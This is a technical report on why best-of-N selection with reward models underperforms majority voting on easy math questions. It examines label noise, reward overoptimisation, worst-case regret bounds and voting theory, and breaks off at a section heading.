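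Reward models also make errors on familiar kinds of reasoning. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter process reward model from the Qwen team on a benchmark of labelled steps. The model accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the incorrect ones. The researchers blame this partly on imbalanced training data. In PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' collection of human labels, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the full solutions are, because a failed solution usually contains many correct steps.

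An imbalance like this doesn't necessarily harm best-of-N, which depends only on how the responses rank. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained the reward model to score a correct next step above an incorrect one for the same partial solution, and added difficult incorrect steps to the data. The model then accepted 47% of incorrect steps, down from 69%, but rejected 13% of correct steps, up from 4%. The trade-off between the two kinds of error improved across a range of cut-off scores, which suggests that the ranking got better. They tested answer selection with weighted voting, so it is unclear how much the change would help ordinary best-of-N.

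Other errors come from the labels, especially automatic ones based on a generator's continuations. A common rule counts a step as correct if any of eight continuations reaches the right answer. A capable generator may correct an earlier mistake, and the mistaken step then gets a "correct" label. A correct step also gets an "incorrect" label when the generator fails to reach the right answer in any of the continuations.

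These labels are often wrong. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that they matched human labels on only 61% to 67% of steps, depending on the generator. Zhang and colleagues labelled 860,000 solutions this way and also had a large language model check the steps. The two methods agreed on where the errors were for only about 40% of the solutions.

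When Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight continuations to succeed before accepting a step, their reward models got worse. A stricter rule removes some steps that passed because of one lucky continuation, but it also marks more correct steps as incorrect, particularly on hard questions where most continuations fail anyway. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, argues that steps accepted because of one lucky continuation behave in training like incorrect steps labelled as correct.

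*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared automatic labels with human ones on 3,400 solutions. When a strong Qwen model supplied the continuations, labels that placed the first mistake too late were concentrated on questions the model usually solved, probably because a model that finds a question easy can often recover from a bad step. With a Llama model, these errors were spread more evenly. Overall, labels were still more accurate on questions the labelling model found easy.

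Xie and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether better labels improve a reward model's choices. They trained three versions of a reward model from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, each on 128,000 solutions. The first used the original automatic labels. For the second, they stopped counting a continuation as a success if a language model found that it had succeeded by correcting the step being labeled. For the third, they also revised labels during training when the labels differed sharply from the reward model's predictions. Each version then chose among eight responses from Qwen2.5-14B.

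| Method | GSM8K | MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response at T = 0 | 94.4 | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| Majority voting | 95.0 | 81.8 | 75.8 |
| Best-of-8, original labels | 91.8 | 75.9 | 71.5 |
| Best-of-8, self-corrections removed | 95.0 | 80.2 | 74.7 |
| Best-of-8, labels also revised in training | 95.6 | 82.1 | 75.9 |

With the original labels, best-of-8 did worse than a single response. Correcting the labels removed the deficit against voting both on GSM8K, where the generator gets nearly every question right, and on average across the four sets. This is good evidence that flaws in training data can make a reward model lose to a vote on easy questions. But the researchers changed only the labels and added no examples of rare mistakes, so the improvement could have occurred even if rare answers weren't the problem.

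## Second explanation: taking the highest score exploits any error

Li and colleagues look for the cause of the failure in the reward model, but the cause may instead be the selection rule, which relies on the single top score. If so, any imperfect reward model will fail once it has enough responses to choose from.

Suppose each sample has a 0.5% chance of being a wrong response that outscores every correct one. Best-of-N then gives a wrong answer whenever at least one of the N samples is such a response. The probability of this is 1 − 0.995^N, or about 4% with 8 samples, 15% with 32 and 47% with 128, however easy the question is. Majority voting on an easy question would hardly be affected, because even 128 samples contain fewer than one such response on average.

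Extra samples also make it more likely that a correct response is available, but on an easy question this benefit stops growing after very few samples. The table adds this benefit to the example, assuming the reward model ranks all other wrong responses below the correct ones.

| Samples | Best-of-N accuracy, pass rate 90% | Best-of-N accuracy, pass rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 98.4% | 5.8% |
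| 8 | 96.1% | 14.4% |
| 32 | 85.2% | 40.7% |
| 128 | 52.6% | 48.7% |
| 512 | 7.7% | 7.7% |

Accuracy on the easy question peaks at 3 samples, and accuracy on the hard one peaks at about 80. An experiment that draws 128 samples for every question is far past the best number for easy questions and only a little past it for hard ones.

Overrated responses can be much rarer than 0.5% and still matter. In the MATH-500 experiment with 128 samples, the process reward model chose a wrong answer on 28.9% of level 2 questions. If every question in that level had the same chance of producing an overrated wrong response, a chance of about 0.27% per sample would be enough to explain this. For level 1, where the reward model missed 11.7% of the questions, the chance would be about 0.1%. A lower rate at level 1 makes sense, because a generator that is wrong 0.2% of the time can't produce overrated wrong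 responses 0.5% of the time. This may be why the reward model's largest loss came at level 2 rather than level 1.

The errors could also be concentrated in a few questions. If 5% of responses were overrated on 29% of the level 2 questions and none were overrated on the rest, best-of-32 would already get about 23% of level 2 questions wrong, and going to 128 samples would add only a few points. With a uniform rate of 0.27%, best-of-32 would get about 8% wrong, and the errors would more than triple by 128 samples. Accuracy at several sample sizes, reported separately for each level, would show which distribution is closer to the truth.

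### Early evidence of overoptimisation

This explanation predates the experiments on easy questions. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that their verifier became less accurate beyond about 400 samples per problem. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". Letting several of the highest-scored solutions vote improved accuracy. The best number of voters was 3 to 5 with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200.

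These problems were not easy for the generator. A 6-billion-parameter model of the kind they used solved only about 20% of them with a single response. The decline they found is therefore evidence that large searches can go wrong, but it is weak evidence about easy questions in particular.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges and called its scores "gold". They trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its preferences. One of these proxies then picked the best of n responses to a written instruction, and the researchers recorded the gold score of its choice. As n increased, the gold score rose and then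 fell. For best-of-n, it followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd), where d = √KL and KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

R is the average gold score of the chosen response minus the average for a single sample. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection moves the distribution of responses from the generator's own. For best-of-n it depends only on n, and the logarithm is natural. The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

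The formula describes a slow decline, because KL grows only with the logarithm of n. If quality peaked at 32 samples, 94% of the gain would remain at 128 samples and 71% at 1,000. The gain would disappear only at about 59,000. Accuracy on the easy question in the example above falls much faster. Gao and colleagues' result supports the general pattern of a rise followed by a fall, but gives no reason to expect steep losses at 128 samples.

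The researchers also found that β shrank steadily as the proxy got larger, so bigger reward models resisted overoptimisation better. They then compared a 1.2-billion-parameter generator with a 6-billion-parameter one. The larger generator gained less from selection, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. The stronger generator therefore had less to gain from the reward model but was about equally exposed to its errors, as one would expect if reward models lose their advantage as questions get easier. However, the comparison involved only two generators and used general instructions, not specifically mathematics.

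Training the proxy on more data also improved the gold scores, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for that effect. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses this gap by treating the amount of preference data and the strength of selection as separate budgets.

### Ordinary noise is not enough

Gao and colleagues also gave a reason to doubt that any error is enough to make harder selection lower true quality. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. For each extra point of score, expected quality rises by the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, half of each extra point reflects quality and half is noise. Harder selection then raises true quality by less than it raises the score, but still raises it. Gao and colleagues proved a similar result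 for small bounded noise.

The same holds when responses are simply right or wrong. Suppose correct responses score 1 on average and wrong ones 0, with normal noise of standard deviation 1 around each. The odds that a response is correct are then about 4.5 times those of a random response if it scores 2, and about 12 times if it scores 3. Best-of-N therefore gets more accurate as N grows, even though the reward model makes many mistakes. Majority voting could still do better by improving faster, but the accuracy of best-of-N would not fall.

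Best-of-N picks roughly from the top 1/N of what the generator might write, as ranked by the reward model, so accuracy falls only if wrong responses are over-represented among the very highest scores. Many errors in ranking middling responses may do no harm, but a few wrong responses at the top can lower accuracy even when the reward model ranks nearly everything else correctly. It is therefore too strong to say that taking the highest score exploits any error.

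Since quality did fall in their experiments, Gao and colleagues concluded that simple noise could not be the whole cause. They mainly blame responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This makes the second explanation close to the first, because both require a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar responses.

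### Search guided by the score

If strong selection is the problem, using the reward model more aggressively should hurt accuracy more. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found this on easy questions in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They used PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model, with a process reward model on 500 MATH test problems. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by pass rate, estimated from 2,048 samples per problem.

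The paper compares sampling complete solutions with beam search, which uses the reward model while the generator is still writing. In the version of beam search analysed by difficulty, the generator writes N possible first steps, the search keeps the quarter with the highest scores, and the generator writes four continuations of each. This repeats until the solutions are finished. Both methods choose the final answer by weighted voting, so the method that samples complete solutions, which the paper calls "best-of-N", does not simply return the response with the highest score.

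At the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew from 4 to 256, but weighted voting over complete solutions did not. At levels 3 and 4, beam search did consistently better than weighted voting. Neither method made much progress at the hardest level.

Snell and colleagues suggest that the reward model scores most responses to easy questions correctly, so further optimisation mostly amplifies irrelevant features that it has learned to score highly. Search sometimes found solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little content, or that were only one or two steps long. A version of the search that looked several steps ahead before scoring generally did worst for the same budget, though partly because looking ahead uses computation.

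Weighted voting adds up scores, which normally protects against a single overrated response, but beam search can remove that protection by making a rare mistake common. With a budget of 256, it keeps 64 partial solutions at each step. Suppose the reward model overrates one that contains a mistake, and keeps overrating everything that follows from it. That partial solution will have 4 descendants among the 64 after one more step, 16 after two and all 64 after three. If the generator had written 256 complete solutions independently, the mistake would have stayed rare. This is an inference from how the search works, and Snell and colleagues' results don't establish that it caused the decline under weighted voting.

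They first tried a reward model trained on PRM800K, the collection of human step labels, and found it easy to exploit even with best-of-N. They suspected this was because GPT-4 had written the solutions in that collection, so they trained a new reward model using PaLM 2's own solutions. If they were right, the damage from strong selection depends heavily on how well the reward model's training data matches the generator.

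Beam search can also fail without a reward model. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters on AIME and GPQA Diamond. Their beam search kept the continuations to which the generator assigned the highest probability. Wider beams either lowered accuracy or made no difference. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-235B solved 33.3% of the problems with a beam width of 8 and 83.3% with a majority vote over 8 samples. DeepSeek's R1 solved 70.0% and 83.3%, respectively.

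This is at most an analogy. The probability a generator assigns to a text is an imperfect guide to whether the text is correct, and searching hard for probable text can go wrong in much the same way as searching for a high reward. But the experiment can't show what errors reward models make, and its question sets are difficult.

### The worst-case bound

Theoretical work makes the argument more exact. It assumes that each response has a true reward between 0 and 1, with 1 for the correct answer, and that the reward model estimates this reward. The mean squared error, ε², is the squared difference between the estimate and the true reward, averaged over the responses the generator would write. Regret is the best possible true reward minus the expected true reward of the response the method chooses. When every answer is either right or wrong, regret is the probability of returning a wrong one.

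*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proved that the worst-case regret of best-of-N grows in proportion to √(Nε²), apart from logarithmic factors. "Worst-case" means that for a given average error, some combination of generator, reward model and true rewards makes best-of-N do this badly. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to methods that submit k answers and succeed if any is correct. For these methods, the worst-case regret is at least a constant times the smaller of 1 and √(Nε²/k).

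This report covers methods that return one answer, so k is 1. With ε² = 0.01, the expression √(Nε²) equals 0.28 for 8 samples and 0.57 for 32, and reaches 1 at 100 samples. The bound doubles each time the number of samples quadruples. These values aren't predicted error rates, because the theorem doesn't specify the constant.

The bound grows because a small average error still allows large errors on rare responses. A response with probability α contributes α times its squared error to the mean squared error. That contribution can't exceed ε², so the error on that response can't exceed √(ε²/α). The table shows this limit for ε² = 0.01.

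| Probability of the response | Largest possible error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 |

An error of 1 means that the reward model gives a completely wrong response a perfect score. A reward model with a low average error can still make an error that large on an answer that appears in 1% of samples, but not on one that appears in half of them. On an easy question, a rare wrong answer can therefore get a perfect score, but the correct answer is common, so its score can't be far off. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.9, its score can't be more than about 0.11 too low.

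Two complete solutions are almost never identical, so nearly every solution is rare, including the correct ones. The argument works better for groups, such as all the solutions that end in the same wrong answer. Then α is the group's total probability, and the root-mean-square error within the group is at most √(ε²/α).

A group of responses with a total probability of 1/N has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in N samples. Substituting 1/N for α gives a possible error of √(Nε²), the same expression as in the bound. As N increases, best-of-N draws rarer responses, and the reward model can make larger errors on them with the same average error.

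For questions with only right and wrong answers, the risk of error grows more slowly at first. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the reward model gives perfect scores to the 0.5% of responses it overrates and is almost exactly right about the rest. The mean squared error is then about 0.005. With 8 samples, best-of-N errs about 4% of the time, which is roughly Nε², whereas √(Nε²) would be 20%. The square root applies when responses can be partly right, because even a small overestimate can then make an inferior response win.

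### Limits of the theory

Di and colleagues' theorem does not cover easy questions, because for a single submitted answer it assumes that the correct answer has a probability of at most one half. The 0.5% example shows that a similar failure is possible when the correct answer is much more common, but the theorem can't be used to work out how bad that failure can get.

Majority voting has a worst case too, because it tends to fail when a wrong answer is more common than the correct one. Di and colleagues proved that even weighted voting with a perfect reward model can fail if the correct answer is rare enough, so their analysis doesn't favour voting in general.

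The use of mean squared error is open to question because best-of-N depends only on how a reward model ranks responses. Multiplying every score by ten doesn't change which response best-of-N picks, but it changes the mean squared error a great deal. The problem is especially clear for reward models trained on pairs of responses, because their scores have no fixed scale. Huang and colleagues note that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be too pessimistic as a result.

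Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure error by how often the reward model and the true reward disagree about which of two typical responses is better. They judge a method by its win rate, the chance that the response it picks beats a typical response from the generator, with ties counting as half. By these measures, best-of-N is optimal when N is well chosen, but it can fail when N is too large. They add that for right-or-wrong rewards, a well-tuned best-of-N is also optimal under Huang and colleagues' analysis.

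This suggests that taking the highest score is a reasonable rule that researchers often apply to too many samples. But N is hard to choose. In the earlier example, the best N was 3 for the easy question and about 80 for the hard one, and someone using the model wouldn't know in advance which kind of question they had. Huang and colleagues similarly say that it may be impossible to know when overoptimisation will begin for a particular prompt.

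### Accuracy curves up to 512 samples

Real reward models show the rise and fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, presented at ICLR, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested best-of-N on GSM8K with 1 to 512 samples per problem. The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the main reward model was OASST, a general model of human preferences. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. The 95% confidence intervals were ±1.2 points at the peak and ±0.3 points at 512 samples, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two small Skywork reward models.

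Very few overrated responses could cause this decline. If every problem that best-of-N got right at its peak were equally likely to produce one, a rate of about 1 in 5,000 samples would account for the decline.

Huang and colleagues had already found the same pattern on GSM8K with the OASST reward model. As the number of samples increased, the scores of the selected responses stayed high while their accuracy fell.

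Yu and colleagues give an example of a wrong response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The problem asks for the difference between Raymond's laundry and David's, which is 100 pounds. The response correctly calculates that David does 100 pounds, but then takes half of David's amount instead of half of Sarah's and gets a difference of 50. It is long, orderly and easy to follow. On another problem, a short correct solution ranked 976th out of 1,000. The researchers conclude that the reward model favours detailed solutions whether or not they are right.

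The first response also left out the final answer line that the prompt required. If the grading program treats a missing line as a wrong answer, some of the decline may come from formatting rather than reasoning. This is a serious possibility for BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical tasks, where accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

The GSM8K curves show that a reward model can do worse with more samples on school arithmetic. They don't compare best-of-N with majority voting or separate easy problems from hard ones, so they don't show that the losses come from the problems that are easiest for the generator. A reward model built for general conversation may also be easier to exploit than one trained on mathematics.

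Di and colleagues tested a specialised reward model, the 7-billion-parameter version of AceMath, with Qwen3-4B as the generator. With 500 samples per question on MATH-500, choosing by score got 83.6% of questions right and majority voting got 86.4%. On the 2024 AIME, the accuracy of choosing by score tended to fall as the number of samples rose from 100 to 2,000. However, the researchers averaged the scores of all responses that shared an answer, then chose the answer with the highest average. This isn't the usual form of best-of-N, and it may be particularly vulnerable to rare answers, as in the ten-sample example.

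### What the selection rule can't explain alone

The worst-case bound shows how badly a reward model could overrate rare wrong answers, but not that real ones do. A reward model with the same mean squared error could instead score rare correct solutions far too low, or do the same to rare wrong answers on questions where some answers are partly right. On an easy question, these errors would do little damage because many well-scored correct responses would remain. The bound alone therefore doesn't explain why wrong responses get the highest scores.

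The rule's effect also varied widely in Li and colleagues' results. At level 2, with the same rule and the same number of samples, their process reward model lost heavily to voting on MATH-500 but not on GSM8K. The difference must come from the questions and from how the reward model scored the responses to them. Xie and colleagues likewise kept the rule but corrected training labels, which stopped best-of-8 from losing to voting on GSM8K.

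## Third explanation: on easy questions the vote is already right

The explanations so far involve reward models' errors and the rule that acts on them, but the accuracy of voting may matter just as much. An easy question is one the generator nearly always answers correctly, so a vote over many samples will almost certainly be right. A reward model can match the vote or do worse, but it has hardly any chance to do better.

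Majority voting correctly answered all but three of the 550 questions in the easiest level of Li and colleagues' three test sets, so even a perfect selection method could have gained only three. By contrast, voting missed 126 of the 133 questions in the hardest level of MATH-500 alone.

### How fast a vote becomes reliable

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, proved a limit on how often a vote fails. Let p₁ be the probability that a sample gives the correct answer and p₂ the probability that it gives a particular wrong answer. If p₁ is larger, the chance that the wrong answer gets at least as many votes in N independent samples is at most

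e^(−N(√p₁ − √p₂)²)

With several wrong answers, adding up this quantity for all of them limits the vote's total chance of failure.

The proof counts each sample as +1 if it is correct, −1 if it gives the wrong answer in question and 0 otherwise. The wrong answer ties or wins when the total is zero or less. Applying Markov's inequality to an exponential of the total shows that the probability of this is at most (1 − (√p₁ − √p₂)²)ᴺ. The formula above is a slightly looser version of this bound.

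If the correct answer has a probability of 90% and a single wrong answer has the other 10%, the limit is e^(−0.4N). The table shows the limit for this case and for two others where the probabilities are closer together.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer | 10 samples | 32 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1.8% | 0.0003% | practically 0 |
| 70% | 30% | 43% | 6.9% | 0.002% |
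| 60% | 40% | 82% | 52% | 7.5% |

These are upper limits on the chance of failure. At a pass rate of 90% with 10 samples, the actual chance is about 0.16%, even if every tie counts as a failure. With 128 samples, a vote is almost certain to be right even at a pass rate of 70%, which fits voting's equal accuracy at levels 1 and 2 of MATH-500.

The limit also suggests that voting's three misses at level 1 did not come from questions with a true pass rate of 90%. Li and colleagues estimated pass rates from only ten samples, so a few harder questions may have been placed in the easiest level. The program may also have failed to match different forms of the correct answer, splitting the votes for it.

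The same formula shows that extra samples quickly make the vote less accurate when a wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. If the correct answer has a 30% probability and a wrong one has 50%, a vote over 128 samples is right at most 3.9% of the time. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) calls voting a "mode amplifier", where the mode is the most common answer.

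Reward models' gains on hard questions are also partly automatic, because a reward model can hardly do worse than a vote that is nearly always wrong.

### The circularity in measuring difficulty

Pass rate and voting accuracy both depend on how often the generator gives the correct answer, so sorting questions by pass rate roughly sorts them by voting accuracy. Best-of-N could then lose to voting on easy questions and win on hard ones even if the reward model were equally good on all of them.

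The table compares a vote over 128 samples with a hypothetical reward model whose choice always has three times a random sample's odds of being correct. Each question has only one possible wrong answer.

| Pass rate | Reward model's choice | Majority voting | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96.4% | 100% | −3.6 |
| 70% | 87.5% | 100% | −12.5 |
| 30% | 56.3% | 0% | +56.3 |
| 10% | 25.0% | 0% | +25.0 |

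The reward model improves on a random sample at every pass rate, but it loses to voting on the easier questions. It loses by more at a 70% pass rate than at 90%, because voting is equally accurate at both while the reward model is less accurate at 70%. On MATH-500, Li and colleagues' reward models also lost to voting by the most on questions harder than the easiest level.

This example is hypothetical, and the objection is an argument from definitions. The closest published version is in Korman (2026), *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*. Korman trained a second model to reconstruct a generator's reasoning from the question and the answer. This model also works as a verifier, by measuring how probable a response's reasoning is given the answer it reached. It isn't a standard reward model, but Korman used it like one, returning the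 highest-scoring of 32 responses.

The generator was a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The two tasks were GSM8K and Countdown, which asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to reach a target. Korman left out questions where all 32 samples were right or all were wrong, because every method does equally well on those. The table divides the rest by whether most samples were correct.

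| Questions | Number | Random sample | Majority voting | Highest verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, most samples correct | 331 | 84.8% | 99.7% | 92.7% |
| GSM8K, most samples wrong | 141 | 21.7% | 19.3% | 38.3% |
| Countdown, most samples correct | 2,096 | 81.6% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Countdown, most samples wrong | 1,387 | 19.6% | 38.8% | 92.9% |

Korman notes that voting is near-perfect when most samples are correct, so the verifier adds nothing on those questions and its advantage comes from the others. This result for voting is entirely circular, because the same 32 samples determine both a question's group and the result of the vote. If more than half of the samples share the correct answer, the vote can't fail. The vote's few failures on Countdown probably come from questions with several correct expressions, which can split the correct votes.

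Korman also writes that voting cannot do better than a random sample when most samples are wrong, but on Countdown voting did about twice as well, probably because the wrong answers were scattered. In an example from *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), the correct answer appears in only 20% of samples but wins the vote because the other 80% all differ from one another.

### Telling a ceiling from a bad choice

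Voting is already right on most easy questions, so a reward model can't gain much there, but this doesn't explain why it loses. Korman's verifier matched voting on the easier Countdown questions, so high pass rates don't always lead to a loss. Xie and colleagues removed the deficit on GSM8K by correcting training labels, which also suggests that high pass rates alone don't cause it.

A random sample is a useful second baseline, because any reward model with useful information about a question should beat it, even if it can't match a vote. On the easier GSM8K questions, Korman's verifier scores 92.7%, against 84.8% for a random sample, although it loses to voting by 7 points.

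Li and colleagues' two reward models look very different by this test. Suppose level 2 consists of questions the generator got right seven or eight times out of ten, so a random sample would be correct about 75% of the time. The outcome reward model scored 92.8% at that level on MATH-500, so it was clearly useful. Its six-point loss to voting is what one would expect when a good but imperfect scorer is compared with a nearly perfect vote.

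The process reward model scored 71.1% at level 2, no better than a random choice. At level 1 it scored 88.3%, although at least 90% of the generator's samples were correct when the researchers sorted the questions into levels. The generator's true average at level 1 may be slightly lower, because some questions were placed there by luck. A ceiling can't explain results that are no better than a random choice. These comparisons are calculated from the published accuracies, and Li and colleagues don't make them.

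The strongest generator in Zhao and colleagues' contest experiments is a similar case. On AIME 2025, best-of-8 barely beat a single sample, although voting's nine-point lead shows that much better selection was possible.

### Difficulty levels set by people

Using difficulty labels that don't depend on the generator reduces the circularity. Li and colleagues did this with MATH's own levels, again using Qwen2.5-3B.

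| MATH level | Majority voting | Best-of-N, process reward model | Best-of-N, outcome reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 93% | 79% | 86% |
| 2 | 80% | 71% | 72% |
| 3 | 76% | 71% | 73% |
| 4 | 61% | 60% | 62% |
| 5 (hardest) | 37% | 46% | 38% |

Voting still leads at the easy levels, though this time it is not close to perfect. At level 2 it missed a fifth of the questions, and both reward models scored 8 or 9 points lower. The level 1 results are less certain because MATH-500 has only 43 questions at that level, so voting leads one reward model by about six questions and the other by about three.

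Li and colleagues conclude that their finding doesn't depend on a specific model. The table only partly supports this, because questions that people find easy also tend to have high pass rates. A difficulty level set by people can contain many questions on which voting is almost perfect and a few on which it nearly always fails.

For example, suppose that 80 of 100 questions come from the two easiest pass-rate levels and 20 from the hardest. With the accuracies that Li and colleagues measured for those levels on MATH-500, voting would score 80% and the process reward model 70%, almost exactly their scores at human level 2. The real mix at human level 2 is unknown, but the process reward model could lose to voting there simply because it loses on questions with high pass rates.

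The same mix doesn't explain the outcome reward model's result, because the model would then score 81%, not the 72% it actually scored. Differences between sampling runs may be part of the reason. This model beat voting overall in the pass-rate table, but here it trails at three levels and leads by only a point at the other two. These results are too unstable to show whether its loss on human-labelled easy questions is separate from the effect of pass rate.

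Snell and colleagues found that difficulty levels based on pass rate predicted the benefit of extra computation better than MATH's human-assigned levels did. They also tried replacing the pass rate with the average score from a verifier, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers. That wouldn't solve the problem here, because a reward model that overrates wrong responses would also make questions look easier than they are.

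Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, object both to human difficulty levels and to dividing questions into five equal groups by pass rate. Their example is Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which has a pass rate above 80% on 76.2% of MATH-500, so even the middle group would contain only questions that it usually gets right. They use fixed pass-rate ranges instead and call a question easy if its pass rate is at least 50%. This makes levels comparable between generators, but it also makes the circularity plainer, because a vote with enough samples must succeed when the pass rate is above 50%.

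A method from *FinExam-10K* (2026), a benchmark of financial questions, would help more. Its difficulty levels come from the results of 17 models, but when evaluating one model, the researchers recalculate the levels using only the other 16. A comparison of voting and best-of-N could likewise sort questions by other generators' pass rates. This would reduce the circularity but not remove it, because the same questions are often easy for different generators.

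### How much a vote should count

*Optimal Aggregation of LLM and PRM Signals for Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out how to combine votes with reward-model scores. Suppose there are m candidate answers, all equally likely to be correct before anyone sees the votes or scores. The generator gives the correct answer with probability q, the pass rate, and each of the m − 1 wrong answers with probability (1 − q)/(m − 1).

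If a given candidate is correct, each response that gives this answer contributes the factors q and the probability that a correct response would get its score to the probability of the observed results. Each of the other responses contributes (1 − q)/(m − 1) and the probability that a wrong response would get its score. The best choice is the candidate with the largest product of these factors.

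Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. One can then subtract the sum that would result if every response were wrong, because it is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect which one wins. Only the responses that give the candidate answer remain, and each adds the weight

w = log[P(score | correct) / P(score | wrong)] + log[q(m − 1)/(1 − q)]

The best rule under these assumptions is therefore a weighted vote. The score term is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which is positive when a score is more typical of correct responses than of wrong ones. The q term is the value of the vote itself. With five candidate answers and natural logarithms, the q term takes these values.

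| Pass rate q | Value of one vote |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.58 |
| 0.7 | 2.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.81 |

At a pass rate of 0.2, the correct answer is as common as each of the four wrong ones, so counting votes doesn't help identify it. Below that rate, the correct answer is less common than the average wrong one, so a vote for an answer is evidence against it.

Seven samples might give the correct answer and one a wrong answer. The seven have scores that are equally common among correct and wrong responses, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. The wrong response has a score that is 100 times as common among correct responses as among wrong ones, which adds log 100, or 4.61.

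If the pass rate is 0.9, the correct answer gets 7 × 3.58 = 25.1 and the wrong one gets 4.61 + 3.58 = 8.2, so the correct answer wins. The wrong answer would need a likelihood ratio of more than 2 billion to overtake it. If the pass rate is 0.2, the correct answer gets 0 and the wrong one gets 4.61, so the wrong answer wins. The two answers tie at a pass rate of about 0.35.

Best-of-N would choose the wrong answer in both cases if that response had the highest score. At a pass rate of 0.9, it would be ignoring very strong evidence from the votes. The formula therefore supports the view that votes should usually decide easy questions, even when the reward model is informative. But best-of-N loses only if the reward model gives a wrong response the top score, so the formula doesn't replace the other explanations.

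### Where the assumptions fail

The formula treats all wrong answers as equally common, but generators often make one mistake more than others. Suppose a generator gives the correct answer 40% of the time and one wrong answer 50% of the time. With five candidate answers, the formula still gives each vote a positive value of 0.98, so extra samples would strengthen the case for the wrong answer unless the scores outweighed the votes.

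The formula also treats the scores as independent. If three samples in the worked example gave the wrong answer, each with a likelihood ratio of 100, their total at a pass rate of 0.9 would be 24.6, almost equal to the 25.1 for the seven correct votes. A fourth such sample would put the wrong answer ahead. But if all of them misread the question in the same way, the reward model has made only one error, which the formula counts as three or four separate pieces of evidence. This matters less when wrong answers are rare, as they usually are on easy questions.

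A score may also mean different things on different questions. Kuang and colleagues found that the best weighting of scores varied widely from question to question. They then tried simulated scores that followed the same two distributions on every question, one for correct responses and one for wrong ones. Their method of estimating those distributions did worse than simpler formulas on real scores but better on the simulated ones. So a likelihood ratio of 100, averaged over a whole test set, could be much too high for the rare wrong responses to an easy question.

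It is safer to assume that samples are independent when a generator answers the same question many times from scratch. That assumption fails for tree search, where solutions share their opening steps, and it can fail when different models vote together. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that correlated errors between models set a minimum error rate for the vote, however many models vote. In its mathematical model, if each voter is right 90% of the time, that minimum is about 0.5% with a correlation of 0.25 and 3.5% with a correlation of 0.5.

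The bound that Nguyen and colleagues proved applies to the pass rate on one question, not to the average over a test set. A generator with an average accuracy of 90% might answer 90% of the questions correctly every time and the rest incorrectly every time, in which case voting would not improve its accuracy.

In practice, the pass rate is also unknown. When Kuang and colleagues estimated it from reward-model scores, their average error was above 0.2 for most models. An error of that size wouldn't matter in the worked example at a pass rate of 0.9, since the seven votes would still win at 0.7, but mistaking 0.4 for 0.2 would change the answer.

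Agreement among the samples can be a badly misleading substitute on hard questions. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) found that in the fifth of cases where a model's samples agreed most, the most common answer was correct only 42% to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the test. When nine of ten samples agree, the question may be easy, or it may be a hard one on which the generator keeps making the same mistake.

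## When the reward model wins and when the vote wins

The three explanations imply different results. If reward models misjudge unfamiliar answers, better training should help, and a reward model that works well with one generator could fail with another. If the problem is picking the highest-scoring answer, accuracy should fall as samples are added. If voting is just hard to beat on easy questions, reward models should beat it wherever it is weak, and should at least beat a random sample everywhere else.

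### Five reward models on the same problems

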